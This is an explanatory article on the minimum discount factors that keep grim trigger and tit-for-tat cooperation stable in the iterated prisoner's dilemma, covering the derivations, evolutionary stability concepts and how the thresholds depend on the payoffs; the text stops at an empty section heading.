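# Minimum discount factors for stable cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

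## What do the discount factor and local stability mean here?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The minimum discount factor is the smallest δ at which a given cooperative strategy is stable. "Stable" has several definitions, and a strategy can be stable under one but not another.

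### One round

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the row player's points.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, this argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs.

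The ordering T > R > P > S combines three conditions. Without T > R, nobody would gain by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation would be stable even in a single round. Without R > P, the players would lose nothing by both defecting, so there would be no dilemma. Without P > S, a player would do better to cooperate with a defector, as in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck and either would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car.

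A further condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the payoffs above, a pair that alternates earns a total of 5 points a round, while a pair that cooperates earns 6. If T were 7, alternating would earn 7 points a round, and steady cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do.

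### Why a known last round is fatal

Repeating the game is not enough to sustain cooperation if the players know which round is last. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, considers a game of exactly six rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate throughout earn 18 points each, and two who defect throughout earn 6 each. No round follows the sixth, so both players defect in it, as they would in a one-round game. Both can foresee this, so their choices in the fifth round cannot affect the sixth, and they defect in the fifth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Sigmund finds this conclusion "bizarre", given how many points the players give up.

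People do not follow this backward induction in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The argument also makes the strange assumption that, even after a long run of mutual cooperation, each player still expects the other to follow the reasoning that ruled it out. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that the induction can also fail when the players are simple machines with too few internal states to recognise the final round.

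Fully rational players can use backward induction without knowing the exact length of the game, as long as an upper bound on it is common knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper and a customer who both know that they cannot trade more than a trillion times can start the induction from the trillionth sale. The standard model avoids this problem by having no upper bound.

### The discount factor

Suppose that after each round somebody throws a die and stops the game on a six. The game then continues with probability 5/6, and that probability is the discount factor: δ = 5/6. The first round certainly takes place, the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of rounds is

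L = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

Everything after the first term is δ times the whole series, so L = 1 + δL, which gives

L = 1/(1 − δ).

For the die, L = 6. A δ of 0.5 means two rounds on average, and a δ of 0.99 means a hundred. Two players who always cooperate earn R in every round, so each expects R/(1 − δ) points, which for the die is 3 × 6 = 18. They would earn the same total in the game of exactly six rounds, but here the players never know that a round is the last. However many rounds have gone by, a player about to move still expects six more, counting the present one.

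δ can also measure how patient the players are. In this reading the game never ends, but a point in the next round is worth only δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. The sum is the same, and so is every result that follows from it. If both effects are present, they multiply. Players who value the next round at 0.8 of this one, in a game that continues with probability 0.9, have a δ of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The political scientist Robert Axelrod uses the symbol w instead of δ, which is more common in later work.

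Both readings assume δ is the same in every round. If the chance of continuing shrank over time on a schedule both players knew, they could work out a round after which expected future payoffs were too small to make cooperating worthwhile, and cooperation would unravel backward from that round.

### Five strategies

A strategy in the iterated game is a rule that fixes a move for every possible history of play. Most of the analysis in this subject uses five simple strategies. The table gives their first four moves against an opponent who always defects, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

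| Strategy | Rule | Moves against ALLD | Own points | ALLD's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | Always defect | D D D D | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| ALLC | Always cooperate | C C C C | 0 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 |
| Tit for tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C D D D | 0 1 1 1 | 5 1 1 1 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever | C D D D | 0 1 1 1 | 5 1 1 1 |
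| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after T or R, change it after P or S | C D C D | 0 1 0 1 | 5 1 5 1 |

WSLS differs from the other strategies in that ALLD exploits it every second round. After being exploited, WSLS defects and gets the punishment payoff, which counts as a loss, so it switches back to cooperating.

TFT and grim trigger look identical in the table because both defect against ALLD in every round after the first. Against an opponent who defects once and then always cooperates, TFT defects once and returns to cooperation, while grim trigger never cooperates again. WSLS also keeps defecting against this opponent, because each defection earns 5, which counts as a win under its rule.

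When any two of ALLC, TFT, grim trigger and WSLS meet, both cooperate in every round, so an observer could not tell them apart. This matters a good deal for stability.

### When can a mutant get in?

Suppose everyone in a large population plays the same strategy, J, until a few players switch to another strategy, I, which biologists call a mutant. Let V(I, J) be the expected total that strategy I earns against strategy J. With δ = 5/6, the totals for three of the strategies are as follows.

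| | against TFT | against ALLD | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| **ALLD** | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| **ALLC** | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, asked when a strategy is *collectively stable*. The condition is that no mutant earns more against J than J earns against itself:

V(J, J) ≥ V(I, J) for every I.

In other words, J is a best reply to itself. Economists call J played against J a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton gave a condition on δ for TFT to be a best reply to itself.

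Collective stability compares the two strategies only against J. Once mutants exist, however, they also meet one another. If they make up a small share ε of the population, a J player's advantage over a mutant is

(1 − ε)[V(J, J) − V(I, J)] + ε[V(J, I) − V(I, I)].

When ε is tiny, the first bracket determines the sign of J's advantage unless it is exactly zero, in which case the second bracket does. J is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS), a concept due to the biologist John Maynard Smith, if its advantage over every mutant is positive when the mutant is rare enough. So for each mutant, either the first bracket is positive, or it is zero and the second is positive. J is *neutrally stable* if its advantage is never negative while the mutant is rare, which also allows both brackets to be zero.

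Against ALLD, the first bracket for TFT is 18 − 10 = 8, so ALLD cannot get in. Against ALLC both brackets are zero. TFT therefore is not an ESS, whatever the value of δ, because ALLC does exactly as well in a population of the two. (García and van Veelen go further and report that no strategy in the repeated game is an ESS once every rule counts as a possible mutant.)

Collective and neutral stability can differ only when there is a tie. Suppose δ had the exact value at which ALLD earned as much against TFT as TFT earns against itself. TFT would be collectively stable, since ALLD would do no better than it, but not neutrally stable, because ALLD would win the tie-breaker. Against an ALLD player, TFT earns 0 in the first round while another ALLD player would earn 1, and both would earn the same in every later round.

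### Strategies that spread

These definitions are static: they compare payoffs and leave out how a population changes. The usual model of change goes back to Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, and is now called the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of those players against the present population, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone, then

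dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to its current share. In a population that is half TFT and half ALLD, with δ = 5/6, TFT players average (18 + 5)/2 = 11.5 points and ALLD players average (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The population average is 9.75, so TFT spreads.

In biology, the equation follows from treating payoff as reproductive success, but it can also describe imitation. Sigmund supposes that each player occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and, if the other is earning more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Averaged over a large population, this gives exactly the same equation. Some other imitation rules also give it, apart from a change of speed, but not all do. If players always copied whoever was earning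 more, the speed of change would not depend on the size of the gap.

Under the equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so any population of identical players is a *rest point*, a state that does not change if left alone. Even a population of only ALLC players is a rest point. "Local" stability concerns what happens when a rest point is slightly disturbed.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the standard definitions. A rest point is *Lyapunov stable* if, for any margin around it, however narrow, a population that starts close enough to the point never leaves that margin. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every population that starts close enough converges to it over time. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable, while a marble on a level table is only Lyapunov stable, because if it is moved a centimetre it stays a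 centimetre away.

TFT shows both kinds of behaviour, depending on which strategy enters the population. If 2% of players in a TFT population are replaced by ALLD players at δ = 5/6, the ALLD players earn about 10 points while the TFT players earn about 18, so ALLD dies out. If the 2% are ALLC players instead, everyone earns 18. Under the equation, their share stays at 2%, and if a further accident raises it to 4%, it stays at 4%. Because nothing pushes the population back, a run of these small accidents can move it far from where it started.

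The static concepts match the dynamic ones as follows, for a population in which everyone plays J.

| If J is … | then the population is … |
|---|---|
| collectively stable | a rest point, with no guarantee about what happens nearby |
| neutrally stable | Lyapunov stable |
| an ESS | asymptotically stable |

Bomze and Weibull (1995) give the result in the middle row in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, for games played in pairs, which include all the games here. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) give a short proof of the bottom row in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They found a quantity that reaches its maximum only at the ESS and rises along every nearby path, so a population that starts near the ESS must converge to it. When the ESS is a single pure strategy, that quantity is the strategy's share of the population. The same paper gives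 examples of asymptotically stable points that are not ESSs, so the converse is false.

The top row is weaker than it looks, since every population of identical players is a rest point anyway. In the exact tie described above, TFT is collectively stable, but a few ALLD players would still spread, slowly at first, because they do slightly better when they meet each other. Hofbauer and Sigmund also list an implication in the other direction, that every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy that fails Axelrod's test therefore fails all the others too, so TFT is not stable under any of these definitions if δ is too low for it to be a best reply to itself.

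These theorems cover a finite list of strategies, but the iterated game allows infinitely many. Whether TFT is asymptotically stable therefore depends on which other strategies are on the list. It is asymptotically stable when ALLD is the only rival and δ is high enough, but adding ALLC removes asymptotic stability at every δ.

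## How is the minimum discount factor derived?

Grim trigger is the easiest cooperative strategy to analyse because one defection against it ends cooperation permanently. No strategy that always cooperates with itself has a lower minimum discount factor. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger's minimum is 1/2. For TFT, which returns to cooperation when the other player does, the minimum is 2/3.

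### Grim trigger

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. A player who never defects earns R in every round, for a total of

R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round earns T. Grim trigger then defects for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, since P > S. The total is

T + δP + δ²P + δ³P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Grim trigger is a best reply to itself if cooperating pays at least as much as defecting:

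R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Waiting before defecting does not change the minimum discount factor. A player who first defects in the tenth round earns the same as a cooperator for nine rounds, then faces the original choice with every payoff multiplied by δ⁹, which cancels from both sides of the inequality.

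The condition can also be written as

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the one-off gain from defecting. On the right, R − P is what the defector loses in each later round, and δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later rounds. In the example, the defector gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points a round, so cooperation is stable only if at least one more round is expected, on average, after the current one.

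*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives the same threshold for "permanent retaliation", its name for grim trigger. Economists often call this threshold the "critical discount factor", as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023). If the payoffs are money and the players discount them at an interest rate r per round, then δ = 1/(1 + r) (Georges, *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*). A δ of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per round, so only very impatient players would fall below it if the game were certain to continue.

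A threat works only if the other player believes it, and people may doubt a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out. Grim trigger avoids this problem. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) points out that defecting is always a best reply to a player who is going to defect. Once somebody has defected, each grim trigger player expects the other to defect forever, so neither gains by cooperating. A pair of strategies is *subgame perfect* if each remains a best reply to the other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

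Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the grim trigger threshold by a different method. In their model, two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy, and strategies can depend only on the previous round. They solved the equations for all sixteen such strategies without randomness and found that only ALLD, grim trigger and WSLS could be best replies to themselves over a range of discount factors. For grim trigger, the range was δ > (T − R)/(T − P), with a strict inequality because they left out ties. TFT is excluded because they also considered what a player should do after an accidental defection, when two TFT players would take turns retaliating. Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out when TFT is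 subgame perfect and found the result sensitive to changes in the discount factor.

### Why no cooperative strategy can do with less

Let J be any pure (non-randomising) strategy that cooperates with itself in every round. Two J players each earn R/(1 − δ). Now suppose J meets ALLD.

J cooperates in the first round, because it has no history to react to, so ALLD earns T. In every later round, ALLD earns T if J cooperates and P if J defects. Nothing J does can push ALLD below P, so

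V(ALLD, J) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

For J to be collectively stable, R/(1 − δ) must be at least V(ALLD, J), which is itself at least T + δP/(1 − δ). This is the grim trigger inequality again, so δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). Grim trigger attains this minimum because it gives ALLD exactly P in every round after the first, the lowest payoff a defector can receive. With the example payoffs, no pure strategy that cooperates with itself is stable when δ is below 1/2.

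Axelrod proves a broader version, which covers any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate. Two players with the same pure strategy always make the same moves, so each earns R or P in every round and at most R/(1 − δ) in total. If the strategy opens with cooperation, comparing it with ALLD therefore gives the same minimum δ, even if the strategy later defects against itself. If it first cooperates in a later round, such as the fourth, a mutant playing ALLD earns the same as everyone else until then, so the comparison starts from that round. For strategies that cooperate only with some probability, Axelrod shows that δ must be "sufficiently large" but does not give a figure.

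A strategy can be unstable even when δ meets the minimum. ALLC is unstable at every δ because ALLD earns T against it in every round, while ALLC earns only R against itself. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, is also unstable at every δ, because a mutant that defects once and otherwise cooperates earns T instead of R in that round and loses nothing afterwards. Under Axelrod's general requirement, a strategy that is never the first to defect can be collectively stable only if a single defection by the other player has some chance of provoking a later defection.

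The retaliation does not have to be immediate, but delay raises the minimum. Take a version of grim trigger that cooperates for one more round after the first defection and only then defects for ever. A defector now earns T twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δT + δ²P/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the example, one round of delay raises the minimum from 0.5 to about 0.71.

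### Tit for tat

TFT retaliates immediately but stops as soon as the other player cooperates again. A mutant can therefore exploit TFT, accept one round of retaliation and then exploit it again, which is impossible against grim trigger. Since there are infinitely many possible mutants, the proof has to reduce them to a short list. Axelrod and Hamilton did this in 1981, and Axelrod gives the full argument in an appendix to the book.

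TFT cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so a mutant can always predict what TFT will do next.

Each time TFT is about to cooperate, the mutant faces the same problem as the last time, because TFT will respond to its moves in the same way and the expected number of remaining rounds has not changed. A move that was best before is therefore best again. The same is true each time TFT is about to defect. So some best reply to TFT must make one fixed move whenever TFT is about to cooperate and one fixed move whenever TFT is about to defect, which allows only four possible rules.

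| Move when TFT is about to cooperate | Move when TFT is about to defect | Resulting moves against TFT |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | C C C C … |
| C | D | C C C C … |
| D | D | D D D D … |
| D | C | D C D C … |

The two rules that begin with cooperation never defect against TFT, so they earn R/(1 − δ), the same as TFT earns against itself. Only ALLD and the alternator, which plays D and C in turn, could earn more. If neither earns more, no other strategy can.

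ALLD earns T once and P in every later round, just as it does against grim trigger. It therefore gives the same bound:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The alternator earns T when it defects and S when it cooperates, because TFT is always copying its previous move. Its total is

T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

For TFT to withstand the alternator, R/(1 − δ) must be at least this large. Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, and so

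δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In each pair of rounds, the alternator first gains T − R by exploiting TFT, then loses R − S by cooperating while TFT retaliates. The loss comes one round later, so it counts δ times as much. A mutant that defects once and then cooperates forever has the same gain and loss, but only once, so it succeeds at exactly the same values of δ.

TFT is collectively stable only if it withstands both mutants, so δ must be at least as large as the larger bound:

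δ ≥ max{(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)}.

If δ lies between the two bounds, one of the mutants still earns more than TFT, which is enough to make TFT unstable. The minimum discount factor for TFT is therefore the larger of the two bounds. Which one is larger depends on the payoffs. In the example, the ALLD bound is 1/2 and the alternator bound is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3, so the minimum is 2/3. This corresponds to an average game length of three rounds, compared with two for grim trigger.

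### The example at three discount factors

The table gives the expected total that each strategy earns against TFT.

| Strategy playing against TFT | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 5.00 | 7.50 | 30.00 |
| ALLD | 5.67 | 6.50 | 14.00 |
| Alternator | 5.95 | 7.81 | 26.32 |

At δ = 0.4 both mutants earn more than TFT, and at δ = 0.9 both earn less. At δ = 0.6 ALLD earns one point less than TFT, but the alternator earns 0.31 more. Comparing TFT only with ALLD would therefore wrongly suggest that TFT is stable at this δ. Georges makes only that comparison, for a game with T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, and acknowledges that showing cooperation beats permanent defection is a "more modest claim" than showing that TFT is a best reply.

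The alternator also earns more than ALLD at δ = 0.4, where ALLD could invade TFT by itself. When TFT is about to defect, the mutant can defect again and earn P, or cooperate and earn S, which lets it exploit TFT again in the next round. Defecting again is better only if δ is below (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 in the example. The best reply to TFT is therefore to always defect when δ is below 1/4, to alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when it is above 2/3.

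A relationship can cross these boundaries when its prospects change. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy. Even its best customers begin to refuse payment, complaining about quality or late delivery, because they no longer expect to need its goods.

The alternator matters even if ALLD is the only concern. At δ = 0.6, the three strategies earn these totals against one another.

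| | against TFT | against alternator | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 7.50 | 4.69 | 1.50 |
| **Alternator** | 7.81 | 4.38 | 1.56 |
| **ALLD** | 6.50 | 6.25 | 2.50 |

A few alternators in a population of TFT players earn about 7.81 each, while the TFT players earn about 7.50, so the alternators spread. But alternators do poorly against each other, and their advantage disappears once they make up half the population. Both strategies then average 6.09. ALLD cannot invade a population of only TFT players, but an ALLD player who enters this mixed population averages 6.38, more than either of the other strategies. Under the replicator equation, ALLD then takes over the whole population.

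### Collectively stable or evolutionarily stable?

Axelrod and Hamilton described TFT as "evolutionarily stable" when δ is high enough, but they proved only that it is collectively stable. TFT is not an ESS at any δ because it ties with ALLC.

In a note to the book, Axelrod recognises that the two definitions differ but says they are equivalent for strategies that are never the first to defect. TFT is a counterexample, but the error does not affect the formula for TFT's minimum discount factor.

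### A test for every strategy

The proof for TFT depends on its short memory, so it does not apply to strategies that use the whole history of play. Axelrod's 1981 article gives a test that identifies all collectively stable strategies. The idea is to track how much a mutant has already earned and to cooperate only when doing so cannot let the mutant's total rise too high.

Suppose that everyone plays strategy B and a mutant A appears. Let Vₙ be A's discounted score against B before round n. If B cooperates in round n, A can defect and take T. The harshest thing B can then do is defect for ever, which still leaves A with P in each later round. Cooperating in round n is therefore safe only if

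Vₙ + δⁿ⁻¹[T + δP/(1 − δ)] ≤ V(B, B).

Axelrod's theorem is that B is collectively stable if and only if it defects whenever this condition fails. The proof is short for pure strategies.

Suppose first that B cooperates in some round where the condition fails. A mutant that reaches that round can defect in it and in every later round, and its total will exceed V(B, B), so B is not collectively stable.

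Now suppose that B defects whenever the condition fails. Whenever B cooperates, the condition ensures that B can still keep A's total at or below V(B, B) by defecting in every later round. Whenever B defects, A earns at most P, which the calculation already allowed for. A's total therefore never exceeds V(B, B), whatever A does.

The test shows where TFT fails at δ = 0.6. TFT earns 7.5 against itself, and T + δP/(1 − δ) is 6.5, so cooperation in round n is safe only if the mutant's score before that round is at most 7.5 − 6.5 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹. The table tracks a game against the alternator.

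| Round | Alternator's score before the round | Highest score at which cooperating is safe | TFT's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | C |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.60 | D |
| 3 | 5.00 | 5.16 | C |
| 4 | 6.80 | 6.10 | D |
| 5 | 6.80 | 6.66 | C |

TFT passes the test for four rounds. It can return to cooperation in round 3 because the alternator has earned 5.00, which is under the limit of 5.16. In round 5 the alternator has 6.80 points, which is over the limit of 6.66, but TFT still cooperates because the alternator cooperated in round 4. A strategy that kept defecting from round 5 on would hold the alternator below 7.5, but TFT cannot do this because it reacts only to the alternator's last move, not to its total.

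When a mutant's score is below the limit, a strategy may cooperate or defect without losing its collective stability. Axelrod uses this freedom to explain why so many different strategies are collectively stable. Strategies that are never the first to defect have the most freedom, because a strategy's score against itself sets the limit, and theirs is the highest possible. Collective stability is necessary for evolutionary stability but not sufficient.

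ALLD passes the test because it defects in every round, including those in which the test requires defection. It is therefore collectively stable for every δ and every set of prisoner's dilemma payoffs, including those for which grim trigger and TFT are also collectively stable.

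## How does the minimum depend on the payoffs?

Grim trigger's minimum discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P). TFT's is the larger of that and the alternator bound, (T − R)/(R − S). Two games with the same ordering of payoffs can therefore have very different minimums. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, TFT's minimum is 2/3, but lowering T to 4 reduces it to 1/3.

### Shifting and rescaling

Each bound is one difference between payoffs divided by another. Adding 10 to all four payoffs leaves every difference unchanged, and multiplying all four by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by 10. Payoffs of 15, 13, 11 and 10, or of 50, 30, 10 and 0, therefore give the same minimums as 5, 3, 1 and 0.

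The replicator equation has the same property. Adding a constant to every payoff raises each strategy's total and the population average equally, and rescaling changes only the speed of the dynamics. In *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, Ramazi and Cao (2019) use the more general rule that the dynamics stay the same if every strategy earns the same bonus against one particular opponent, such as ALLD.

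That rule applies to totals between whole strategies, not to the payoffs of a single round. Suppose players get an extra point whenever the other player cooperates, which raises T to 6 and R to 4. In a one-round game the bonus wouldn't affect a player's choice, because they would get it whether or not they defected. In the repeated game, a player who defects now can lose the bonus later, so grim trigger's minimum falls from 1/2 to 2/5 and TFT's from 2/3 to 1/2.

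Because shifts and rescalings don't matter, two numbers are enough to describe any prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, set R to 1 and P to 0, which leaves

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

Here g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Grim trigger's minimum becomes g/(1 + g), and the alternator bound becomes g/(1 + ℓ). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2.

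Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices that 2,415 people made in 15 published experiments. After accounting for g, ℓ and δ, they found that neither the scale of the original payoffs nor a constant added to them had a statistically significant effect on first-round cooperation.

### Changing one payoff at a time

The table starts from 5, 3, 1 and 0 and raises one payoff by half a point.

| Change | Grim trigger's minimum | Alternator bound | TFT's minimum |
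|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| T = 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| R = 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| P = 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| S = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each payoff's effect has the same direction in every prisoner's dilemma. A higher T raises both bounds, and a higher R lowers both. R has the largest effect because raising it both reduces the gain from defecting and increases what a defector later loses. A higher P raises grim trigger's minimum because it makes permanent defection a milder punishment. It does not affect the alternator bound, because an alternator never earns P against TFT.

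A higher sucker's payoff, S, raises TFT's minimum, even though it reduces the loss from cooperating with a defector. The alternator earns S when TFT retaliates, so a higher S weakens the punishment. Grim trigger's minimum does not depend on S, because a mutant that has provoked grim trigger does best to keep defecting and so never earns S.

Lowering S raises ℓ, which lowers the alternator bound, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people in experiments cooperated less when ℓ was higher. Among people playing their seventh repeated game, raising ℓ by 1 reduced the chance of first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points, and raising g by 1 reduced it by about 12. The thresholds apply when everyone else already plays the cooperative strategy, so a cooperator runs no risk of earning S. People in a laboratory don't know what the other player will do, so they have to take that risk into account.

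Cooperation rises with δ, which fits the theory. When g and ℓ are both 1/2, the minimum δ is 1/3 for both grim trigger and TFT. For people playing their fifteenth repeated game with these payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate first-round cooperation at about 20% when δ is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895. These estimates come from a smooth curve fitted to all the games together, so they cannot show whether cooperation jumps at 1/3.

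### Which mutant sets TFT's minimum?

The ALLD bound and the alternator bound have the same numerator, T − R, so the one with the smaller denominator is larger. R − S is smaller than T − P exactly when

T + S > R + P.

In that case the alternator sets TFT's minimum. If T + S is less than R + P, ALLD sets it.

The condition can be rewritten as T − R > P − S, which means that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The alternator defects only when TFT cooperates, so it gets the larger gain and gives up the smaller one.

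Economists call such games *strategic substitutes*, and games in which defecting gains more against a defector *strategic complements*. For a fixed pair, the distinction determines only which mutant sets TFT's minimum, as long as 2R > T + S. It can matter more when people keep changing partners. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) models a population in which people know each partner only by a record of that partner's own past behaviour. Strategies that tolerate some defections before punishing can robustly support cooperation under strategic complements, but no strategy can do so under strategic substitutes.

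### The donation game

In the donation game, a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Sigmund uses a cost of 5 dollars and a benefit of 15. Two donors each end up with 10 dollars, a player who receives without giving has 15, and one who gives without receiving loses 5. In general,

T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

T − R is then c, while T − P and R − S are both b. The two bounds coincide, so grim trigger and TFT have the same minimum:

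δ ≥ c/b.

A player who withholds one donation from tit-for-tat (TFT) saves c now and loses b in the next round, so donating is worthwhile if δb is at least c. The minimum discount factor is therefore c/b, which is 1/3 in Sigmund's game.

In this game T + S equals R + P, because defecting saves a player c whatever the other does. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls this property "equal gains from switching". Any prisoner's dilemma that has it is a donation game with a constant added to every payoff. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by 5 and subtracting 5 gives 15, 10, 0 and −5, which is Sigmund's game. The rule does not carry over to 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting there gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so there is no single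 cost c.

A δ above c/b also leaves room for forgiveness. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) considers a generous version of TFT that overlooks each defection with probability q. A player who withholds a donation from it loses b in the next round only with probability 1 − q. In a large population, the generous strategy holds out against ALLD if

q < 1 − c/(δb).

With c/b = 1/3 and δ = 5/6, it can overlook up to 60% of defections. At δ = 1/3 it cannot overlook any.

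### Five games compared

| T, R, P, S | T + S | R + P | Grim trigger's minimum (ALLD bound) | Alternator bound | TFT's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 4 | 2/3 | 4/3 | none |
| 15, 10, 0, −5 (donation game) | 10 | 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the third game, mutual defection pays 2, so the alternator gives up a lot by cooperating with a defector. This makes ALLD the more dangerous mutant, and TFT is stable whenever grim trigger is. The same is true in any game where R + P is at least T + S. When T + S is larger, TFT has a higher minimum than grim trigger because it resumes cooperation after a defection.

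### When taking turns pays more than cooperating

In the fourth game the alternator bound is 4/3. Since δ cannot exceed 1, TFT is never stable. The alternator bound is below 1 only if T − R is less than R − S, which rearranges to

2R > T + S.

The condition 2R > T + S prevents a pair from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other. An alternator, which defects first and then switches between cooperating and defecting, takes turns in this way with tit-for-tat (TFT). With T = 7, R = 3 and S = 0, the alternator earns 7 and then 0 in every two rounds, while a cooperator earns 3 and 3. The alternator earns more even if δ is almost 1, and a lower δ favors it further because the 7 comes first.

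Grim trigger, which the alternator can exploit only once, is still stable at δ ≥ 2/3. Two grim trigger players earn 3 points each per round, but they could earn more even without coordinating to take turns. If each independently defected with probability 1/6, each would expect about 3.08 points per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games of this kind "impure" prisoner's dilemmas.

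Whether a game with 2R ≤ T + S counts as a prisoner's dilemma depends on the definition. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) includes 2R > T + S among the requirements, while Dal Bó and Fréchette say only that it is "often required".

### If the reward exceeds the temptation

If R is larger than T and P is still above S, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0.

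Cooperation is then stable even at δ = 0, when the hunters meet only once, and it doesn't require retaliation. ALLC is collectively stable because no mutant can earn more than R in any round.

Mutual defection is also stable, since a hunter gains nothing by going after a stag alone. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Cooperation can therefore fail to get started even though it would be stable between hunters with no patience.

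The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if players choose between TFT and ALLD for the whole game. With per-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 5/6, the expected totals are R = 18, T = 10, P = 6 and S = 5. The ALLD bound of 1/2 is the δ above which the total R exceeds the total T.

### If cooperating with a defector beats mutual defection

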